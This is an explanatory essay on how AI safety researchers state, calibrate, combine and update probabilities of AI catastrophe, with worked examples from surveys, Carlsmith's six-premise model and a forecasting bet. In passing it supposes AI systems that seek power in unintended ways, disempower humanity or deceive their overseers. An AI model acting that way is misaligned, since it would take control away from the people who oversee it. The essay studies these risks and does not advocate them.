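# Probabilities, calibration and steelmanning as working norms of AI safety

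## What the three norms are and where they came from

AI safety researchers, who are concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, often give a personal probability that such harm will occur. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures that there was a real possibility, "maybe 20 percent", that within a year they would no longer be living normally because misaligned AI had left them dead, enslaved or suffering the collateral damage. (Misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend.) Joe Wilkins, who reported the remarks in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (2026), called the appearance bizarre.

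One working norm in AI safety is to state probabilities and revise them in public as evidence comes in. Researchers also try to keep their probabilities calibrated, so that things they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. And they try to steelman, which means answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, even if the opponent did not put it that way.

### Credences and frequencies

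Christiano's 20% is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. It isn't a measured frequency, because there are no past cases of advanced AI to count. When the claim is that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, people in the field call the credence a "p(doom)", though the event and the deadline vary by speaker and can vary within one talk. Christiano also mentioned "something like a coin flip" of an AI takeover, on the condition that developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Wilkins opens the article with the coin flip, leaves out the condition and attaches the one-year deadline from the other estimate.

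In *Bayesian Mindset* (2021), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes a way to find your credence in an event. You imagine a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The most you would pay for it gives the low end of your credence, and the least you would sell it for gives the high end. Karnofsky used this method to estimate whether fully self-driving cars would be on sale by 2030. Buying the ticket for $80 or selling it for $20 seemed out of the question, which left a range from 20% to 80% and a starting point of 50% before any research.

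This method works poorly for bets on the end of the world, since a winner could not spend the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Interpretations of Probability* mentions a man in Britain who, at the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. The usual fix is to define a credence by the price a person considers fair, whether or not they would trade at it.

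A frequency is the share of cases in an actual group where an event occurred. An insurer can find one by counting the houses that burned last year. Counting works badly for events that happen once. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1, whatever its bias. The frequency also depends on the group. A professor who wants to know the chance of living to 80 will get one figure from men, another from non-smokers and perhaps another from a group as arbitrary as philosophers with two vowels in their surname. Forecasters take a base rate from a set of past cases, which they call the reference class. The arrival of machines more capable than people has no obvious reference class.

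Richard von Mises, who defined probability in terms of frequencies in endless sequences, accepted that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. By that standard, Christiano's sentence is meaningless rather than wrong. Someone who thinks of probability as credence can make sense of the sentence, but learns from it only what Christiano believes and needs a further reason to share that belief.

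That reason is hardest to supply under deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the relevant model, the probabilities or the possible outcomes. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the blog The Violet Hour, gives an example close to this. A poker player who knows the rules and the deck does well to work out the chance that an opponent holds a given hand. Someone who doesn't know the rules, the deck or even what a card game is could also assign probabilities, but only to a hopelessly confused list of possibilities, and would be wiser to ask questions first. Much of the argument over p(doom) is about which of these two players an AI forecaster resembles.

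People who overlook a possibility can give inconsistent probabilities, even when each number looks modest. An earlier essay from The Violet Hour quotes a Tumblr writer, Jadagul, who would give 98% to California still being a US state in 2100 and, if asked separately, 98% to the United States still existing then. Together, these answers imply a 0% chance that the United States will still exist but without California. Jadagul complains that people who lack a good sense of the possibilities will keep making this kind of error.

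### Updating, calibration and steelmanning

Updating a credence means changing it in response to evidence. How far it should move depends on how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and Bayes' rule gives the formula. If a fire alarm rings every day at noon, hearing it at noon is not evidence of a fire, because it would have rung anyway. The new credence also depends on the starting one, so two people can see the same evidence, agree on how strongly it supports the claim, and still end up with very different credences.

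Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of a hundred events and about thirty of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. A single forecast is almost no evidence of calibration. If November 2027 passes quietly, that won't refute Christiano's 20%, which left an 80% chance of that outcome. Calibration also brings frequencies back into the theory of probability as personal belief. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who helped found that theory, considered someone who habitually infers from a toadstool's yellow color that it is unwholesome. He thought that person's best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are.

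Steelmanning means answering the strongest form of an opponent's argument, the opposite of attacking a straw man. The Violet Hour cites the writer Nathan Robinson's complaint that the case for AI risk relies on "made-up meaningless probabilities". To steelman Robinson, a defender of the numbers would look for a more careful form of the complaint, perhaps the computer scientist Boaz Barak's argument that people can only make rough judgments about some claims on the far future, such as "possible" or "can't be ruled out", and that a figure would suggest knowledge nobody has. This is harder to answer than Robinson's version, which a defender could dismiss by replying that all subjective probabilities are made up. Researchers disagree about when steelmanning helps and when it replaces what the opponent meant, but it is clearly related to the use of credences. Karnofsky reports that estimating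 and betting produced a habit of almost never ruling out a possibility that someone else is arguing for.

### Where the norms came from

The idea of probability as personal belief took its modern form in the 1920s, when Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti arrived at it independently. Ramsey wrote his key paper in 1926, but it was published only in 1931, after his death at 26. De Finetti had published in 1930. The philosopher Donald Gillies, who tells this history in *The subjective theory*, explains that Ramsey was answering John Maynard Keynes. Keynes held that evidence stands in a logical relation of probability to a hypothesis, and that people can perceive this relation. Ramsey could not perceive it, and suspected that others couldn't either, since they agreed so little about it. He proposed to measure a belief by how far a person will act on it, and used betting as a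 convenient example of such action. He wrote that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", since even someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run.

Gillies prefers the statement of the theory that de Finetti gave in *La prévision* (1937). De Finetti later reduced the theory to a slogan in capital letters, "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". The slogan comes from a preface that the blog Bayesian Spectacles reprints with notes in *Probability Does Not Exist*. In it, he compares belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston and witches. For de Finetti, only what a person knows and does not know matters. It makes no difference whether the future is already determined, and one can have a probability for a digit of π that one does not know.

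Betting puts some constraints on such beliefs. Suppose a football fan will buy or sell tickets that each pay $100 if the bet wins, at $40 for a home win, $30 for a draw and $60 for "home win or draw". A friend buys the combined ticket for $60 and sells the fan the other two for $70. Whatever the result, the payouts cancel and the friend keeps $10. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and Ramsey and de Finetti's central theorem is that people can avoid one only if their betting prices obey the laws of probability.

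Coherence is a weak demand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can be certain of something crazy and still be coherent, so a p(doom) of 1% and a p(doom) of 90% can both be coherent. To find out whose numbers deserve attention, someone has to compare them with what happens. De Finetti did this on a small scale by having students put betting prices on Italian football matches. The porter, who knew more about football than anyone else, also took part and nearly always did best.

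The psychologist Philip Tetlock turned the same exercise into a research program. In his tournaments, volunteers put probabilities on questions about world affairs, and the organizers scored them once the answers were known. The people with the best records became known as superforecasters. The Violet Hour credits this work with showing that people become better calibrated when prompted to think in explicit probabilities. Tetlock's work gave AI safety researchers an empirical argument for a habit whose justification had been mostly philosophical. However, the later essay on the same blog notes that evidence of calibration over longer horizons is limited.

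By then the habit already had a following online. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand pages of essays on reasoning, later collected as *Rationality: A-Z*, which became the core reading of the forum LessWrong and the rationalist community around it. Yudkowsky treats Bayesian probability as the standard for all good thinking. The critical essay *Against strong bayesianism* quotes a passage in which he grants that people may be unable to compute the ideal answer, but holds that the theory will explain the successes and failures of whatever approximation they use. Yudkowsky was also among the first to argue at length that advanced AI could kill everyone, and many readers met both ideas in the same place. Karnofsky observes, however, that the essays contain little guidance on writing down actual probabilities.

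Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, supplied more of the numbers. The Violet Hour lists some that were prominent at the time of writing: about 50% for smarter-than-human machines by 2040 from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, about 1 in 3 for permanent technological stagnation from the philosopher William MacAskill, and about 1 in 6 for human extinction in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. (Ord's figure also covers other permanent losses of humanity's potential.) The essay states the underlying norm as "If it's worth doing, it's worth doing with made up numbers". It denies that this follows from the theorems about betting, though effective altruists did take inspiration from Bayesian theory.

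A proof about reasoners with unlimited computing power does not show whether a person with limited time will think better by writing down "20%". The later essay borrows a dialogue by the researcher Richard Ngo in which Bob has persuaded Alice to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Alice asks whether she should consider every far-fetched hypothesis, and whether each hypothesis must describe the entire universe. Bob repeatedly has to answer that a human cannot do that and should use common sense.

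Karnofsky's essay, from December 2021, is the best short account of what these influences had become in practice. "Bayesian mindset" is Karnofsky's name for trying to approximate an ideal in which every decision rests on probabilities and values. For example, travel insurance that costs $10 and has a 1% chance of recovering a $500 fare is worth $5, so it is not worth buying. For larger questions, one asks what one would expect to observe if an opinion were right, puts a probability on that, and says how much one cares about the outcome. The method appeals partly because it separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Karnofsky quotes members of Congress debating a spending bill and cannot tell whether they disagree about how the bill will affect future wages or about how much those wages matter compared with people in need today.

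Karnofsky is enthusiastic about this mindset but has reservations, and one of them applies directly to p(doom). People who feel that an event is almost impossible sometimes give it a probability of 1% or 10% anyway, because a lower figure would seem overconfident. Karnofsky calls these "modesty probabilities". A 10% chance of catastrophe may therefore reflect months of analysis or only a reluctance to seem overconfident, and a listener who hears only the number cannot tell which. Karnofsky also described the whole mindset as a social technology "with little evidence behind it and a thin track record".

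### Two research communities

"AI safety" can mean preventing any harm from AI, but a particular community uses the term more narrowly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write that this community's subjects include aligning advanced systems with human interests, resistance to adversarial inputs, tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability (the study of how a model computes its outputs) and, increasingly, governance. They argue that its members often describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems, though many would accept the broad definition if asked. Some members expect catastrophe within a few years, others think it unlikely, and some distrust p(doom) figures altogether.

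AI ethics is the research community concerned mainly with discrimination, labor, power and other documented harms of AI systems. Much of the community works on fairness, accountability and transparency. Its topics, according to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, include algorithmic bias, misinformation, breaches of privacy, the use of artists' work without consent and the private concentration of power. It is no more uniform than AI safety. A computer scientist who measures error rates and a philosopher who writes about corporate power may have little in common beyond the label. The two communities overlap. A safety researcher may want interpretability tools to catch a model that deceives its overseers, and a researcher on discrimination may want the same tools because whether a system discriminates can depend on how it reaches a decision. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would like both kinds of work to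 be treated as one field.

### Custom without a rulebook

No journal or regulator requires AI safety authors to state a p(doom). Christiano gave the 20% in a lecture. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was responding to a former colleague's post on X when he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Speakers choose the event and the deadline themselves. They don't have to show a calculation or record the forecast for later scoring, and if they never update it, they face at most criticism from their peers.

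The norms include limits on their own use. According to The Violet Hour, effective altruists will follow speculative reasoning a long way, but when it implies they should put all their resources into one strange cause with a low chance of success, they usually take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. They have no formula for where to stop, but at some point a conclusion strikes them as "just too wacky" and they go back to common sense.

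## How a probability of doom is put together

To estimate a probability of doom, a person has to decide what counts as doom, by what date it would have to happen, and what to assume. People often leave these choices unstated, and two people who choose differently can give very different numbers even if they agree about what is likely to happen.

### Event, deadline and conditions

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who quote a p(doom) mean human extinction, while others include outcomes such as civilizational collapse. Surveys and forecasting projects mostly ask about extinction, the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses control of its future. A catastrophe that killed 10% of people could still leave more than seven billion alive. An AI system could also disempower people without killing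 anyone, so a person can coherently think disempowerment more or less likely than mass death.

The choice of event can change the probability a lot, as forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) show. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys this panel, which had 339 experts when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. In the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). For an AI-caused catastrophe by the same deadline that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the median expert's figure was 2%, about thirty times lower.

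Other researchers use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts conducted in late 2025, counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Its experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe of this kind within five years. The LEAP experts put the chance of their own, far deadlier catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030. Someone who saw only the word "catastrophe" might think the two groups held opposite views.

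Deadlines are simpler, because a later deadline can only raise the probability. The LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030 becomes 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. But many people give no deadline. A note in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three estimates of extinction risk. Hubinger's, mentioned above, is more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without saying by when. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. We can't tell from these numbers whether Williams is more pessimistic than Irving, because Williams might expect a slowdown.

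To turn a conditional estimate into an unconditional one, you need the probability of the condition. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance of doom by 2050 if someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by then, and a 50% chance that someone does. If you ignore the risk from weaker systems, your unconditional p(doom) by 2050 is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. A colleague who agrees with you about the danger but sees only a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2050 would get 3%. Your estimates differ because you disagree about the pace of technology, so an argument about alignment would not resolve the difference.

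LEAP's experts answered both kinds of question. If AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert gives an AI-caused catastrophe a 1% chance by 2050. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median is 5%. In their written explanations, the experts agree that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagree about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

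### One person, several answers

Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023) listed estimates from well-known people in the field, ranging from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky, with Christiano at 10–20%. Soon afterwards, Christiano published *My views on "doom"* (2023) to clear up confusion over numbers he had given on a podcast. The post gave different answers for different versions of the question.

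Paul Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%: a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, and a 7% chance that those systems don't but a later generation, built by AI, does. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those 20 points, and causes such as a more destructive war accounted for the other 9. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in some way within the same ten years. That total includes the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and another 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a forum post, charts all of these estimates.

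A journalist could truthfully report Christiano's p(doom) as 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%. By his figures, most humans die in fewer than half of the futures he counts as irreversibly bad (20 out of 46). He explained in the comments that "most" meant more than half, so the 20% is not an estimate of extinction.

All of these estimates are conditional on people making realistic efforts to prevent disaster. When a commenter asked about a world with no effort to avoid takeover, Christiano raised the 15% to about 50%, and to perhaps 80–90% if the neglect went on indefinitely. But he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent possibility, since companies want products that do what customers ask. The coin flip in his 2026 lecture is the same kind of estimate.

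Christiano also asked readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might give 50% one day and 66% or 33% on another without having learned anything. Only the 15% figure had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend that anyone defer even to that.

### Judging directly and multiplying premises

Christiano's numbers are mostly direct judgments. He thought about the question and wrote down a best guess, much as Karnofsky did with the ticket on self-driving cars. This method is quick and lets the forecaster use considerations that are hard to put into words, but someone who disagrees with a bare 20% has no stated reasoning to dispute.

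The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to fix this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith broke the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their own situation well enough to gain power (65%).
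2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value of humanity's future (95%).

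Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. A critic can say which premise is wrong and see how much changing it affects the result. Raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80%, for example, doubles the result to 10%. The 5% covers only one route to catastrophe, so a person who also worries about engineered pandemics or an AI-assisted dictatorship would have to add something for those risks.

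Products of this kind are sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Six premises at 80% each give a final probability of 26%, while six at 60% each give 4.7%. Few people could explain why a premise about technology decades away deserves 80% rather than 60%, yet making that choice for all six premises changes the answer more than fivefold.

Yudkowsky thinks the method also has a systematic bias, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Listing enough supposedly necessary steps and giving each a moderate probability can make almost anything look improbable. In his standard example, the forecaster Nate Silver wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%, and Trump won. One surprise doesn't discredit a 2% forecast, but Yudkowsky's explanation of how such forecasts go wrong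 is plausible. People are reluctant to give any step more than about 90%, and they overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a step. When they estimate a later step, they also don't fully take into account that the earlier steps would already have happened, which would often mean that the world is different from what they had thought.

A simple case shows how large this last error can be. Suppose AI is either hard or easy to control, with equal probability. If it is hard to control, each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. If it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Each premise then has a 60% probability on its own, and multiplying the six gives 4.7%. But the probability that all six are true is about 27%. If the first premise is true, AI is probably hard to control, so the second should get 75%. If the first five are true, the sixth should get about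 90%.

This example also shows how to reply to Yudkowsky's objection. Multiplying the numbers is valid as long as each one is conditional on the earlier premises, which is what Carlsmith asked for. The mistake is in the inputs, and a forecaster can look for it by estimating the probability of the whole claim directly and asking why the two answers differ. A forecaster also can't reject low products on principle, because plans that need six things to go right often do fail. Whether Carlsmith's own inputs were too low is a separate question, though he later raised his total to more than 10%.

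The estimate also depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it needs six things, each 80% likely, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of doom 74%. Carlsmith's list and a list like this one may both look reasonable, but a person who wrote down both would have to explain why the probability of doom from one and the probability of survival from the other don't add up to 100%.

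### Pooling many people

A third method is to ask many people and combine their answers. The rule for combining them can matter as much as who takes part. Suppose five experts give doom probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Their mean is 23.2% and their median is 5%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, you convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives roughly 0.001, 0.01, 0.053, 0.25 and 9. You then multiply these, take the fifth root (about 0.065) and convert it back into a probability of 6.1%.

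The mean is right if you believe that one of the five experts has the correct probability and you have no idea which. But it depends heavily on the highest figure. Without the expert at 90%, it falls from 23.2% to 6.5%. The geometric mean of odds has the advantage that new evidence which doubles every expert's odds also doubles the pooled odds. But it is very sensitive to answers near zero. If the most optimistic expert says one in a million instead of 0.1%, the pooled figure drops from 6.1% to 1.6%, and if that expert says zero, the pooled figure is zero. The median doesn't change in either of these last two cases because it ignores how far out the extreme answers are, which is a drawback when a small minority has good reasons for alarm.

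The best-known survey of AI researchers has the same problem. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, asked them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer among the 1,321 who got this version of the question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Both figures correctly summarize the same answers, though the mean is about three times the median.

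No rule for combining answers can correct for an unusual group of respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the question to people attending a talk at Harvard. Before the event, their mean was 50.5% and their median was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend such a talk are probably more worried than most. But the adapted wording also specified "unimpeded" AI development, and capabilities had advanced in the two or more years since the original survey, so the audience alone can't explain the gap between the two surveys.

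Researchers can now also pool forecasts from AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September, collects probabilities of various disasters from four leading models and takes the median. Each week, every model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. In the first published results, the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

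These models were trained on much of the same text, so their four answers carry less information than four independent opinions would. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, posed the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers and warned that the answers probably echo training data, including published polls of experts. AIRO's models can also look up such polls. Their agreement with human forecasters is therefore weak evidence that either group is right.

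### Current estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) opens by contrasting an estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with those of LEAP's experts. The table adds AIRO and the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

| Respondents | Date | Event | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | Median of individual forecasts | 0.3% by 2030; 2% by 2050; 5% by 2100 |
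| AIRO (four AI models) | September 10, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | Median of the models' forecasts | 0.47% by 2030; 6% by 2050; 12.3% by 2100 |
| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median of individual answers | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | Human extinction within the next few decades, according to the Forecasting Research Institute | One person's judgment | 25% |

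Only the LEAP and AIRO rows describe nearly the same event, and for the period to 2050 the AI models' probability is about three times the experts'. The models also give a higher probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 (8.5%, against the experts' 4.2%), so part of the gap may have nothing to do with AI.

Amodei's 25% and the experts' 2% may well reflect a real difference of opinion, but we can't tell from them how large it is, because Amodei didn't name a particular event. He said at an Axios event that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That would surely include a world in which a few people used AI to rule everyone else forever, which LEAP's question would not count. If he meant extinction, the disagreement is even wider than the more than tenfold gap between the figures, since extinction is a much narrower event than the death of a tenth of humanity,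 which LEAP asked about.

The AI Impacts row is the oldest and covers the broadest event. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024, and AI has changed a lot since both rounds. The 2023 round is still the most quoted, and its organizers have published an unusually detailed defense of its methods.

### Wording and response in the AI Impacts surveys

The 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) had three versions of the extinction question, and each respondent got one at random. The first asked about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, with no time limit. The second added "within the next 100 years". The third asked only about extinction or disempowerment resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the first two versions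 and 10% for the third.

These medians are in the wrong order. Extinction from losing control of AI is only one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, the most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control brought a vivid scenario to mind. If the 100-year deadline had any effect, it should have lowered the median, but the median wasn't lower.

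Questions about timing produced a much larger discrepancy. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about all human occupations becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. The milestones differ, but a machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job, and it is hard to see why full automation should become possible 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this kind of sensitivity to framing among the well-documented faults of expert surveys.

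Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported the most extreme wording effect in 2023. They showed some respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". These answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage, which suggests that someone who answers "5%" may only mean that the probability is small.

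Grace answers this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Someone who believed the probability was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave figures well above 5%, and they can't all have been trying to express something tiny. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject would be expected to correct such an error, but their numbers were similar to or slightly higher than everyone else's. Grace also notes that, as far as she knows, only one study has found the effect. These are good reasons to doubt that the researchers' 5% stands for one in ten million. They don't show that 5% is a stable belief, and the lightning example may have pulled people's answers down just as asking for a percentage may pull them up.

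Critics have worried more about who answered the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. When Grace (2024) presented the results in a forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter objected that only 15% of the people invited had taken part. Researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently.

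AI Impacts had tried to keep people's views about AI risk from affecting whether they answered its survey. It wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Respondents were paid about $50. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The response rate was 15%. Katja Grace of AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for mailings as large as this one. A later survey that recruited AI researchers in a similar way had a response rate of 4%.

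Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm, and their median was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject particularly interested them, so even if safety researchers were overrepresented, they were too few to have produced the result. Women were less likely to respond than men and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their absence would have lowered the median.

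This makes it unlikely that worried researchers inflated the median, but it doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond think. Half of the respondents, or about 7% of everyone invited, put the risk at 5% or more. That is enough to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously, and Grace sees refuting that claim as one of the survey's main uses. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and doesn't think anyone should act on the exact numbers.

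Grace also concedes that the survey can't separate extinction from the other terrible outcomes in the question. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover any future that would in effect be the end of humanity, even if some people were still alive. But several respondents wrote in about risks other than extinction, and in Grace's experience AI researchers are often more worried about those. The probability that respondents give to everyone dying could be well below 5%.

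## How credences are updated in public

The estimates in the table above will go out of date as evidence comes in. The size of each revision should follow Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose you give a claim 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and then see evidence that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Your new odds are 3 to 4, or about 43%. A colleague who started at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and agrees with you about the ratio now has odds of 3 to 49, or only about 6%.

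The same rule works for comparing two forecasters. The ratio is then the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave.

### The Olympiad disagreement

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about how AI would progress. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely than Christiano did, and they looked for an event on which their predictions would differ within a few years. They chose an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano put the probability at less than 8% that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest would win gold within the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked what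 Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his mind. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change implies a likelihood ratio of 2, and the second a ratio of about 2.3. He published these numbers three years before the result, so he could not have chosen them to fit it.

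Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold in July 2025, which tournament forecasters had also thought unlikely, and Christiano confirmed that it had happened. An observer with no prior preference between the two men would start at odds of 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio was 16/8, or 2, so the observer should now give odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, that Yudkowsky is the better guide. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been 84/92, and the observer would have moved only from 50% to 48%. Christiano expressed these updates in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won, and Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit if none did.

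But 67% is too high if the question is whose general outlook on AI is better. To answer that, the observer needs the probability of a gold medal if each man's outlook is right, which may differ from the numbers Yudkowsky and Christiano gave after at most a few hours' thought. Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. When a commenter suggested a ratio of about 1.05 instead of 2, he agreed that the larger shift was unreasonable as a recommendation and moved it to a footnote. A shift from 50% to about 54% is reasonable, and it follows if the observer thinks a gold medal was 13% likely on one outlook and 11% likely on the other.

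The exact wording of a forecast matters too. On the prediction market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano pointed out before the result that Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while his own 8% was for a system built before the contest. He would have given about 10% if an AI had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems, which would cut the ratio to 1.6. He also thought that wanting to be consistent with his first, much lower guesses had kept his final number down, which is a drawback of forecasting in public.

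### Conservation of expected evidence

Before the contest, the neutral observer would have given a gold medal a 12% chance, halfway between 8% and 16%. A 12% chance of moving to 67% and an 88% chance of moving to 48% average out at 50%, where the observer started. The same is true of any evidence E about any claim H:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Your current credence should equal the average of the credences you might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each is. Rationalists call this conservation of expected evidence. Suppose your p(doom) is 10% and a laboratory is about to publish a safety test. If good and bad news are equally likely and bad news would raise your credence to 15%, good news must lower it to 5%. If bad news has a 20% chance and would raise your credence to 30%, good news must also lower it to 5%.

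If a model's bad behavior in a test is evidence of danger, good behavior in the same test has to be at least slight evidence of safety. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the violation of this rule with witch trials, as the priest Friedrich Spee described them in 1631. An evil life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were thought to try to appear virtuous. Joe Carlsmith once overheard a milder version of the error from someone worried about AI, who would accept empirical arguments for concern but "only a priori arguments for comfort".

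A reasonable update may be very small. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about arming Ukraine. In one, each new weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and in the other it has none. If the theories start at even odds, three weapons without a strike lower the probability of the first only to 48.5%. People who warn of unlikely disasters can therefore reasonably change their minds only slightly when nothing happens, as long as they do change them.

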